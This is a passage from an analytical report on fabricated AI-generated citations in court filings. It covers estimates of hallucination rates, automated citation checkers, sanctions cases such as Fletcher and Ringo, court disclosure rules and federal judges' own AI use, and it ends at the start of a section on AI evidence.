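The breakdown of cases by country is also an unreliable guide to where AI fails most. Robert notes that Charlotin's American coverage is particularly strong because information about American courts is easier to get. In Canada, a free public database called CanLII holds judgments from all the country's courts, and Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal's remark that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American litigant may need a subscription to do the same. Courts and opponents in Canada may therefore catch a larger share of fake cases, though litigants there also have less excuse for filing them.

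### The missing denominator

Charlotin told Robert that he started the database to find out whether, and to what extent, hallucinations were an issue. He has concluded that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Whether 2,334 cases is a lot depends on how many filings people prepared with AI, which the database was not designed to record.

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to lawyers, makes a rare attempt to estimate how often court cases involve AI hallucinations. It compares the roughly 955 American cases then on Charlotin's list with the about 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, and gets a rate of one in about 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this counts only the errors that someone caught. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate measures how often a court case leads to a recorded AI error,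 not how risky AI-assisted filings are.

A better denominator requires an estimate of how many filings people draft with AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) gives one only for people who sue in federal court without a lawyer. It covers about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33% of these cases before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 16.94% afterward. Their filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly. *Pro Se Automation*, using 4.6 million federal cases, finds nearly the same rise, from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

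A rise in the number of people suing without a lawyer doesn't prove that they used AI, so Cohen-Sasson also examined 12,842 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in two large categories of case, civil rights and "other statutory". Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI-written prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson took the share of later complaints that scored above a threshold and subtracted the share of earlier ones that did. The difference, which AI may explain, was 13.9% for complaints that people wrote freely, 4.3% for those on standard court forms, and 9.8% for both together. With other thresholds, the first figure ranged from 10.3% to 15.4%.

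The net share closely tracks ChatGPT's weekly user count from quarter to quarter, which supports the method. But the method picks up only visible traces, and someone who used a chatbot for research or rewrote its draft would leave few. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, and research showing that detectors disproportionately flag non-native English speakers.

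State courts may see much more AI drafting. Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from near zero in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for Santa Clara and San Francisco combined, excluding debt collection cases. The Stanford team also found that a single detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, so such estimates are fragile. To calibrate their detectors, the researchers used filings from Charlotin's database, which AI had almost certainly helped to write, and measured how many new complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. Careful users' filings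 may resemble the database filings less, so this method probably undercounts AI drafting.

### A worked estimate

Under five assumptions, these figures give a rough estimate for self-represented plaintiffs in federal trial courts from ChatGPT's release to the end of September 2025.

1. They brought about 73,000 cases, which is Cohen-Sasson's 6,423 a quarter over 34 months.
2. They drafted 9.8% of the complaints with AI, the net share for all complaints in the two categories that Cohen-Sasson examined. Two alternatives are 13.9%, the share for freely written complaints, and one third, roughly the Santa Clara figure, which is probably too high for this earlier period.
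3. Courts recorded about 80 cases of AI errors by these plaintiffs. Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases with self-represented litigants in October 2025, and half of the comparable entries on Charlotin's page in May 2026 (12 of 24) came from federal trial courts.
4. Each recorded case is one of the 73,000, and the plaintiff used AI for the complaint as well as for the document that contained the error.
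5. The detection rate, meaning the share of cases with an AI error that had reached the database by then, is somewhere between 1% and 50%.

Dividing the 80 recorded cases by the detection rate gives the total number of cases with an error. Dividing that total by the number of AI-assisted cases gives the share of AI-assisted cases that contain an error.

| Detection rate | Cases with an AI error | Error rate if 9.8% used AI | If 13.9% used AI | If one third used AI |
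|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 800 | 11% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 8,000 | Over 100% (impossible) | 79% | 33% |

The results range from 0.7% to 100%, a spread of more than a factor of 100. Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when results differ by that much, and their advice is sound here. A judge could use the published data to defend the view that almost every AI-assisted filing by a self-represented plaintiff contains something false, or the view that fewer than one in a hundred does.

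The assumptions also bias the error rates in different directions. Charlotin's list includes prisoners and self-represented defendants, whom Cohen-Sasson leaves out, so 80 may be too many. Hidden AI use would make the number of AI-assisted cases too small. Both would make the error rates in the table too high. Charlotin has since added older cases that he had missed in 2025, and leaving them out would make the rates too low, though a low detection rate already allows for that.

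The exercise still shows that an error rate as low as one filing in 50,000 is not credible for this group. Even if AI had helped with all 73,000 cases and courts had recorded every error, about one case in 900 would contain an error. To match a rate of one filing in 50,000, each case would need more than 50 AI-assisted filings. Clio's figures suggest an average of about five filings of any kind per case, although federal cases may well have more. If 9.8% of the cases used AI, the recorded errors alone affect about one in 90 of those cases, compared with Clio's one in 41,000. Most of that difference comes from the choice of denominator.

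The tests of ChatGPT can narrow the estimate of the detection rate a little. If these plaintiffs had filed documents with about 11 citations each and checked none of them, the error rates of the better GPT-4o version and GPT-5.1 imply that between 13% and 53% of the documents would contain a false citation. The 80 cases courts recorded would then be between 0.6% and 9% of the documents with false citations. If some plaintiffs checked their citations or cited fewer cases, fewer documents would contain false citations, and the detection rate would be higher.

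The detection rate may also be low because some cases end before an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up the citations. Cohen-Sasson found that among finished cases with freely written complaints, 47.8% of those with complaints flagged as AI-written ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. The flagged complaints also contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words against 4.4, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

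None of this applies to lawyers. They may check citations more carefully, and their opponents more often have the means to check them, but no comparable study estimates the share of lawyers' briefs written with AI's help.

### More use, more errors or more checking

Growing use of AI is the best-supported explanation for the rise in recorded false-citation cases. Self-represented plaintiffs now file over 50% more federal cases than they did before ChatGPT, and every attempt to measure AI drafting has found that it grew from almost nothing.

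Changes in the error rate per citation don't explain the whole rise in cases, because the free version of ChatGPT was much more accurate in late 2025 than in 2023. They may explain part of it, since the false-citation rate in Liu and colleagues' test was about five times higher for GPT-5.1 than for the best GPT-4o version, and Charlotin told OPB that the number of cases took off in 2025. People may also have checked less as the tools improved, because a reader has less reason to suspect a draft when one citation in 80 is false than when one in four is.

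Other people are checking citations more. Nobody was collecting these cases systematically on this scale before April 2025, and many entries on Charlotin's page now credit volunteers or other trackers. He has also used cases from the database to help build an automated reference checker. Publicity adds to the count too. He told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week for the first six months, and a judge who reads one is more likely to look up an unfamiliar case.

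The decline in 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools, which may be right, since AI drafting apparently kept growing. But judges may also have stopped remarking on an error that no longer surprises them, and the database excludes cases where the court makes only a passing reference to it. The errors may also have become harder to see. Demir counts 933 cases in the database, 42% of the total in October 2026, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Courts probably miss more of these errors than invented cases, so the true share is likely to be higher. A court that relaxed because it saw fewer invented cases could be missing more errors than before.

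### How often people got citations wrong before AI

An AI error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with, and nobody seems to have measured the human rate properly. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson state in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that hallucinated citations were "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. Their longer paper cites a 2009 decision from Puerto Rico that discussed a made-up citation, which shows that such citations existed but not how rare they were. Before 2023, a judge who found one had no database to send it to and little reason to think it was part of a pattern.

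The same paper contains indirect evidence. To build a test for citation checkers, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and planted errors in half of them. One checker also flagged mistakes that nobody had planted, and the researchers confirmed that 17 of these were the original lawyers' errors. Seven were misspelled names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Five were small misquotations, and two were wrong page numbers within the right case. Only three were wrong volume numbers, such as 216 instead of 276, that would send a reader to the wrong place.

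Those three errors are the closest human equivalent to the errors in the ChatGPT test. The excerpts contain about 4,200 citations, so the human error rate is about 0.07%, or 0.24% if the checker examined only the 30% of the material set aside for testing. The best ChatGPT version's rate of 1.23% is at least five times as high, and GPT-5.1's is at least 27 times as high. The comparison is weak because three errors are very few, the checker may have missed others, and appellate lawyers are more careful than most people who file court papers. The researchers also left a few doubtful references unresolved.

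Errors by lawyers and by AI differ more clearly in kind than in rate. In all 17 of the lawyers' errors, a reader can tell which case was meant and can usually find it by correcting a digit or a letter, which is impossible when the case is invented. If judges treat a fake citation as worse than a typing error, they are responding to a real difference, not just an unfamiliar one. Lawyers compare less favorably on misdescribing real cases, which they did long before chatbots, though these data don't measure how often.

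### Could automatic checking supply the missing rate?

Liu and colleagues built a test of whether AI can catch false citations. It combines excerpts from legal briefs with 300 AI-written statements of holdings, and contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have something wrong. The researchers gave five models access to legal databases and web search, and let them look things up step by step. They also tested Claude Code, a commercial AI agent, running the model Opus 4.8.

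| | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors found | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Nonexistent cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed decisions found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 52.8% | 3.6% |

A court could not run such a checker on every filing and trust the results. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, far more than in ordinary briefs. Suppose that only one citation in 100 were bad and the Claude agent still flagged about 6% of good citations, as it did in the test. Then only about one flag in 11 would be correct, and most accusations a judge made by relying on the flags alone would be false.

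Many of the false alarms arose because CourtListener, the free database that the checkers searched, lacked about 10% of the citations in the original briefs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Someone with a Westlaw subscription could clear up most of these false alarms in a minute or two each.

That makes the checkers more useful for measuring how common false citations are than for policing individual filings. A court or a researcher could run a checker on a random sample of filings and have a person look up everything it flags. GPT-5 missed none of the nonexistent cases in the test, so this should find nearly all of them, including those that no judge or opponent noticed. If about 1% of filings contain a nonexistent case, a sample of 1,500 would estimate the rate to within half a percentage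 point. The same check on filings from 2019 would give the rate for filings written without AI, and comparing the two rates would show how much false citation has increased without anyone having to guess which filings AI helped to write.

Such a study would take some effort. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps to check a short excerpt, usually with only a couple of citations, and the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones chatbots make. Still, the effort seems small compared with that of holding hearings on the cases already found, and courts have the filings the study would need.

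## Sanctions, court-wide rules and judges' own errors, 2025 to 2026

As recorded cases of false citations multiplied in 2025, judges imposed heavier penalties, and several courts adopted rules for a whole district or state instead of leaving the matter to individual judges. The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed AI certificate in 2024 and still did not want one in 2026, even though it thought the problem was getting worse.

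### *Fletcher* and the count of 239 cases

A trial judge ordered Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 in legal fees for suing two companies without properly investigating his client's claims. Jaffer appealed to the Fifth Circuit, and his colleague Heather Hersh signed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. The appeal succeeded anyway, but Chief Judge Elrod (2026) ordered Hersh to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*.

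Hersh attributed one quotation to the other side's brief and the rest to real decisions, so checking that the cases existed would have caught none of the 21 errors.

When the court asked Hersh for an explanation, she first said that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and she admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly. The judges searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. Elrod wrote, much as Castel had in *Mata*, that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lesser sanction.

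To show that the problem was growing, Elrod cited 11 decisions from trial courts within the Fifth Circuit and Charlotin's database, which then listed 239 American cases involving lawyers. The database had listed 114 such cases in October 2025, so the count more than doubled in just over four months. The increase is good evidence that courts were handling more of these cases and that any lawyer could have heard of the risk. Elrod concluded that ignorance was no longer an excuse. The count can't show that the error rate among lawyers who used AI was rising, because more lawyers were using it, but Hersh's penalty did not depend on that rate.

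The rising number of cases did not change the court's view on rules. Many of the 13 public comments on its proposed certificate had called the certificate unnecessary, and two years later Elrod still described the existing rules as "well equipped" to deal with AI.

### A price for each false citation

In December 2025, in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Oregon's Court of Appeals set standard fines: $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented statement of law or false quotation. The lawyer in the case was fined $2,000 for two invented citations and one invented statement of law. Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) chose the amounts after looking at penalties in other states, which ranged from $1,000 in Illinois and Utah to $10,000 in California. The opinion gives three reasons for treating false citations as serious, none of which depends on how often AI makes such errors: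 the lawyer breaches professional duties, the court loses time it needs for other cases, and invented precedents undermine a system that depends on real ones.

In March 2026 the judges applied the tariff to a much larger case, *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces most of the decision. The lawyer, whom ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) identifies as William Ghiorso, had filed a brief with at least 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations. Under the tariff he would have owed $16,500 (15 × $500 plus 9 × $1,000), but the judges capped the fine at $10,000. Ghiorso had answered the court before *Ringo* set the tariff, had explained in detail what went wrong, and had reportedly introduced new checks in his office. But the opposing lawyer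 had told him about the false citations in April 2025, and he did nothing until the judges questioned him in November.

Ghiorso's account of the error suggests a weakness in rules that require lawyers to disclose only whether they used AI. His office already prohibited AI for legal research and drafting. He said that AI had produced only an outline, and that his staff found the false cases through an ordinary web search and copied them without looking them up. The judges did not accept everything he said as fact, but if he was right, he could have sincerely certified that nobody drafted the brief with AI. Looking up each case would have exposed the false ones, whatever their source.

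ComplexDiscovery suggests that law firms compare the cost of checking an AI draft with the penalty they would face if every citation in it were false. This comparison greatly overstates the expected fine. In the tests of ChatGPT described earlier, a document had about 11 citations. At GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, an unchecked document would contain 0.72 false citations on average, which would cost $361 under Oregon's tariff if courts noticed them all. If courts notice one false citation in ten, the expected fine is about $36 for a GPT-5.1 document and about $7 at the best version's error rate of 1.23%. The tariff alone would then justify a $20 check of the GPT-5.1 document, but not of the best version's. Lawyers also risk professional discipline, paying the other side's legal fees and public embarrassment, which probably deter them more than the fine does.

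Oregon courts kept finding false citations after *Ringo*. In April 2026, Lagesen (2026) ordered lawyers in *Williams v. Honl* to pay $8,044.25 toward the other side's fees and called the matter the latest in a series. In June the state's highest court dealt with the problem for the first time, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). These cases are weak evidence of whether the tariff works, because courts often punish an error long after the lawyer made it. Ghiorso filed his brief 13 months before *Ringo*, and the court had struck the brief in *Williams* by January 5, 2026, barely a month after *Ringo*.

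### When the client loses the case

The harshest sanction in an American court is to end the case, as Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan did in February 2026 when she entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, a company sued over trademarks. Affable lost without a decision on the merits. Its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had filed false citations three times, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the company's remaining remedy may be to sue its lawyer for malpractice. In October, in what appears to be the same case, a judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered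 To Pay $39K*).

In Oregon's federal court, a family's dispute over a winery ended similarly. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) recounts that Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, partly because the evidence suggested that one of them had helped produce the false material. Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume" and used the *Ringo* tariff to fine the lead lawyer $15,500. With legal fees, the total for two lawyers came to about $110,000, according to the ABA Journal.

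The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. They had ignored an order to explain themselves, and both had disciplinary records. ComplexDiscovery reports that the judges chose a high figure because smaller fines had not stopped such cases. The judges left open whether AI was to blame, and held that a lawyer must personally read every citation, however it was generated. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog (2026) nevertheless introduced it as the court's first decision on cases "hallucinated by artificial intelligence". Readers who learn about the case from such reports may count it as another AI failure.

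| Case | False material | Sanction | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ringo*, December 2025 | 2 citations, 1 statement of law | $2,000 | Apologized without a clear explanation |
| Winery case, December 2025 | 15 citations, 8 quotations | Claims dismissed; $15,500 fine; legal fees | Lacked candor; a client may have taken part |
| Affable Avenue, February 2026 | False citations in three filings | Default judgment | Continued after the judge's warnings |
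| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | 16 quotations, 5 misstatements | $2,500 | Gave misleading answers |
| *Whiting*, March 2026 | More than 24 citations | $30,000 in fines; legal fees; double costs | Defied an order to explain |
| *Doiban*, March 2026 | 15 citations, 9 quotations | $10,000 | Stayed silent for seven months |

Judges mainly increased penalties for conduct that can be proved within a single case, such as dishonesty, defiance or repetition. They were much less consistent about the amounts. Under Oregon's penalty scale, Hersh would have owed $16,000 for her quotations alone, more than six times what she paid.

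Totals of these penalties can also mislead. ComplexDiscovery reported at least $145,000 in sanctions across the United States in the first quarter of 2026, and described an explosion in March after only $250 in February. The tally was incomplete, because it left out Hersh's $2,500 penalty from February. Sanctions of $109,700 in Oregon and $30,000 in the Sixth Circuit make up 96% of the total. One is apparently the winery case that Clarke called an outlier, and it doesn't show what a typical lawyer who files a false citation can expect.

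### Rules about AI and rules about citations

ComplexDiscovery counted more than 300 federal and state judges who required some form of AI disclosure by early 2026. Two years earlier, about 30 federal judges had signed AI orders, though that figure excludes state courts. The newer court-wide rules differ mainly in what triggers them. Some apply when a filer has used AI, and others apply to every citation.

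| Court | Requirement | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court in Hawaii, 2023 | Declare the source and verify that the material is not fictitious | AI, or paid material not tailored to the case |
| Federal court in Nebraska, 2024 | Certify in each brief that no generative AI was involved or that a person checked the text | Every brief |
| Federal court in western North Carolina, 2024 | Certify that no AI was involved, except in standard research tools, and that a person checked every citation | Every brief |
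| Federal court in northern Texas | Disclose generative AI on a brief's first page | Generative AI |
| Florida state courts, 2026 | Represent that every authority exists and is accurately cited | Every filing |
| Illinois Supreme Court policy | No disclosure; judges should not require it | Nothing specific to AI |
| Federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, 2026 | No AI order; judges will sanction nonexistent citations | A false citation |

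A Nebraska case shows that a litigant can break an AI certificate rule without causing the harm it was meant to prevent. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a self-represented plaintiff who used AI without including the certificate. Judge Gerrard found no substantive misstatements of law in the brief and declined to strike it, but warned the plaintiff that repeated violations could bring sanctions. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska proposed removing the AI certificate and requiring only that people who use generative AI verify their filings (*Summary of 2025 Proposed Amendments to Local Rules for Public Comment*, 2025).

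Federal judge Leslie Kobayashi in Hawaii also has a separate AI disclosure order, according to the law firm Cades Schutte (2024). The federal court in northern Texas, where Starr's order started the trend, now has its own disclosure rule. Michelle Yeary, a lawyer who surveyed such rules for a blog on drug and device litigation, found that the judge there may also ask which parts of a brief were prepared with AI.

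The Florida Supreme Court made the clearest break with AI disclosure rules. Several of the state's judicial circuits had recently ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), issued on May 28, called these orders reasonable but replaced them with a single statewide sentence. Any lawyer or self-represented party who signs a filing now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". An accompanying order bars lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, though they can still warn people about AI. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit rescinded its order within days (*Admin Order 26-24* (2026)).

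Florida's judges justified the change by the "demonstrated risks of generative AI" and gave no error rate. Their rule, like California's proposed comment on candor, doesn't need one, whereas a disclosure rule does, because it singles out AI-assisted filings and makes sense only if those filings are false noticeably more often than others. The court adopted the rule without first asking for comments, then allowed 75 days for them. A quick process can therefore produce a narrow rule, although these judges could learn from the local orders they were replacing.

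Under the new rule, signers vouch for the grounds of their filing only "to the best of" their knowledge, but their statement about authorities has no such qualification. Someone who mistypes a page number has technically broken the rule, although judges can choose not to impose a sanction. It is less clear whether a real case is "accurately cited" when the filing misdescribes its holding. *A positive step* (2026), a blog post welcoming the rule, assumes that the signer vouches for the description too. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* is clearer. It requires people who use AI to verify that each case exists, that each quotation appears in it, and that each paraphrase is objectively reasonable. Hersh's brief would have passed the first check and failed the other two.

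Florida's approach may spread. The same blog post quotes a Reuters report that a federal magistrate judge asked the judiciary's national rulemakers to consider a similar policy. *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026) reported that a committee advising the Pennsylvania Supreme Court was seeking a verification rule in November to keep fabricated and misleading information out of filings. Texas may go in the opposite direction. Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock said the state's Supreme Court would discuss a complete ban on AI in legal proceedings, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

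A statewide policy guarantees uniformity only if it binds local judges, as Florida's does. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy is only guidance, and several of the state's judges require disclosure of AI use anyway. In April 2025 Illinois's 19th Judicial Circuit Court, north of Chicago, adopted its own *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation*, which defines AI as "any technology that simulates human intelligence". That definition could cover much more than the chatbots the order names.

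The federal judges in Alexandria decided they did not need an AI order. Judge Leonie Brinkema announced this at a lawyers' lunch in June 2026 and added that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026).

### Whether disclosure orders reduce errors

Ryan Walter argues in the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) that disclosure requirements of all kinds are failing. Like Grossman, Grimm and Brown in 2023, he reasons that a lawyer reckless enough to ignore Rule 11 will ignore a certificate too. As evidence he gives more than 1,500 recorded cases in the United States in three years, over 650 of them from 2026. (That is close to the worldwide total in Charlotin's database at the time. About two thirds of those cases were American, so the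 American figure was probably nearer 1,000.)

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Between hype and fear*, explains why she issued guidance in Colorado instead of a standing order. Knowing that a lawyer used AI does not tell her whether the filing is accurate. She worries that a certificate would give false assurance and distract courts from less visible problems, such as bias and overreliance on AI. She also thinks differing orders are hardest on small firms and people without lawyers, and could discourage them from using a helpful tool. In her guidance, she tells them to check their work, protect confidential information and take responsibility for what they file.

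Her first point is right about any single filing, but disclosure could help a court decide which filings to check. Suppose 10% of AI-assisted filings contained an invented case and only 0.1% of the others did. A clerk with time to check 100 filings would find about ten bad ones by checking those that disclosed AI use, and probably none by checking the rest. The value of disclosure therefore depends on error rates, which courts haven't measured, and on whether careless filers disclose.

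Walter's totals can't show whether the orders worked, because they would probably have risen even if the orders did. If people filed three times as many AI-assisted documents and an order halved the share with false citations, the number of bad filings would still rise by 50%. The national total also combines courts that have orders with courts that don't. If orders covered a tenth of all filings and prevented every error in them, the total would fall by only 10%, which growing AI use could easily hide. A disclosure order may also raise the count by prompting clerks to look up more citations. For the same reasons, the modest decline in recorded cases later in 2026 is not evidence that the orders succeeded.

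A better test would compare similar courts with and without orders, before and after the orders began. Researchers would draw random samples of filings, whether or not anyone disclosed AI, and check every citation. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares of filings with a nonexistent case before and after in the courts with an order, and B₀ and B₁ are the shares in the other courts, the estimated effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

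For example, the share might rise from 2% to 3% in courts with an order and from 2% to 4% in the others. Errors would have become more common everywhere, but the order would have prevented one bad filing per 100 filings. Researchers would need about 8,400 filings in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, even if filings were independent. The automatic checkers described earlier could do most of the checking.

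The choice of courts matters as much as the sample size. Judges often issue an order after an unusually bad run of filings, and filings would probably improve over the next few months even without it. Comparing judges in the same courthouse would help, because many federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Researchers could then compare about 5,300 filings submitted to judges with orders and 5,300 submitted to their colleagues without them, and would not need filings from before the orders. But lawyers who check their citations for a strict judge may start checking them for every judge, which would make the orders look less effective than they are.

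Florida offers another way to test whether disclosure prevents errors. Some of its circuits had AI orders until June 15, 2026, and others had none, but all now have the same rule. If disclosure had been preventing errors, false citations should have risen after that date in the circuits that had orders, relative to those that had none. The result would show whether disclosure adds anything to a general duty to cite real cases, and most courts now have to decide whether to require it. Neither Walter nor Dominguez Braswell cites a comparison of either kind.

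Walter wants to replace disclosure with an "authentication folder". Lawyers would file a copy of every case they cite, and software would reject a filing if any copy were missing. He assumes that nobody can produce the text of an invented case, but in *Mata* LoDuca gave Castel what purported to be copies of eight decisions. To catch invented cases, the software would have to compare each copy with a reliable database. To catch invented quotations from real cases, it would also have to search the copies for each quotation. Still, having to download each case would make lawyers look for it, which a certificate does not do.

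### Two judges' faulty orders

In July 2025 two federal judges had to take back their own decisions. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misreported outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programs in public schools. The original order named people who had nothing to do with the case and misquoted the law.

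Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the courts, wrote to both judges on October 6. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI, how the errors had escaped review, and why the original decisions no longer appeared on the public docket. Both judges replied that the drafts had gone out before their usual review. Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against his chambers' policy. Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Neals put his policy in writing. Wingate added a second reviewer and told staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases to each draft, which is close to what Walter proposes for lawyers.

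Like Ghiorso's office, Neals's chambers had prohibited this use of AI and still produced false citations. Both relied on people to obey the ban, and nobody looked up the cases before the documents went out.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) forwarded the two replies to Grassley on October 21 with a letter from its director, Robert Conrad. He explained that an AI task force he had set up earlier in the year had sent interim guidance to all federal courts on July 31. The guidance came just after the two faulty decisions and before Grassley's letters. It cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that they verify everything AI produces, and reminds them that they are accountable for any work done with AI's help.

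On lawyers' errors, Conrad wrote in his letter that his office was aware "anecdotally" of judges acting against false AI-assisted filings but did not track such actions nationally. The office publishes statistics on comparable sanctions only for bankruptcy courts, because a statute requires them.

Judges and lawyers have much the same duty to check AI's work, but the consequences of failing differ. A lawyer can face a fine, a public reprimand or the loss of the client's case. The guidance for judges only recommends that they verify AI's work and consider whether to disclose AI use, which many judges require of lawyers. An appeal court can reverse a faulty decision and anyone can file a misconduct complaint, but Rule 11 doesn't apply to a judge's own orders.

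Some of this difference is reasonable. Fining judges for mistakes in their rulings could threaten their independence, and both judges corrected their mistakes. But a false citation does more damage in a court order than in a brief, because the parties have to obey the order and other courts may rely on it. The judges were also treated more leniently about disclosure. The Fifth Circuit increased Hersh's penalty partly because she had not mentioned AI in her first reply. Neals and Wingate did not publicly attribute their errors to AI until about three months later, when a senator asked. When Ghiorso said that his staff had found the false cases, the Oregon judges still held him responsible as the person who signed.

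Two faulty decisions show that a false citation can get through a judge's chambers the same way it can get through a small law firm. They are almost no evidence of how often AI introduces errors into judges' work, because federal judges issue an enormous number of orders and nobody has checked a sample.

### What federal judges report about their own use

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Northwestern University, supplies part of the missing denominator. It randomly sampled 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied in December 2025. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. They preferred tools designed for law, with 38.4% having used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% ChatGPT. Legal research was the most common use (30%),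 and 1.8% had used AI to draft documents for the court record.

The 61.6% figure may be too high. On a later question, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had just reported using one of the tools. If those 15 judges' later answer was correct, only about 49% had used AI. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the 15 may have forgotten or may use the tools too rarely to count it.

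Nonresponse is a bigger problem. The researchers' margin of error, about nine percentage points, accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that judges who use AI were more or less willing to answer. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't narrow the range. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to say anything about that group.

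The judges' written comments reflect both experience and anecdote. One judge lacked experience with AI and had reservations "based on publicity concerning hallucinated research results". Another wrote that recent errors in other judges' opinions were preventing the judge from "exploring AI further at this time". That judge is in the trap Dreyfuss and Raux describe, in which people who avoid AI after a failure never see it succeed. A third called the reports of invented cases "terrifying" and based the chambers' AI policy on them.

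Other judges had evidence of their own. One law clerk finished a memo and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake. The sample is small, but the clerk checked all of it, so it is much stronger evidence about that tool than a news story would be. The judge didn't know which tool it was, however. Another judge let clerks try Westlaw's CoCounsel and then banned AI for research and decisions, because the judge's team thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

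Judges who used AI more were not clearly more optimistic about it. Overall, judges were almost equally divided between optimism and concern about AI in the courts. Magistrate judges had the highest share of daily users (12.5%), and more of them were optimistic (47%) than concerned (30%). District judges were the most likely of the three larger groups never to use AI, and more of them were concerned (48%) than optimistic (40%). But bankruptcy judges, who were the most likely to use AI at least weekly, were also more often concerned (50%) than optimistic (40%). With only 30 to 43 judges in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

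## Rules on AI-generated and faked evidence, 2023 to 2026

AI can also mislead a court through evidence. A party may offer an AI system's conclusion, such as a facial recognition match, or pass off an AI-generated recording as genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, whose judges and lawyers draft changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has studied AI evidence since October 2023, according to the law review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Unlike the judges who wrote the first standing orders on AI, its members asked how often faked recordings came up before deciding whether to act.

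### Who would have to prove what

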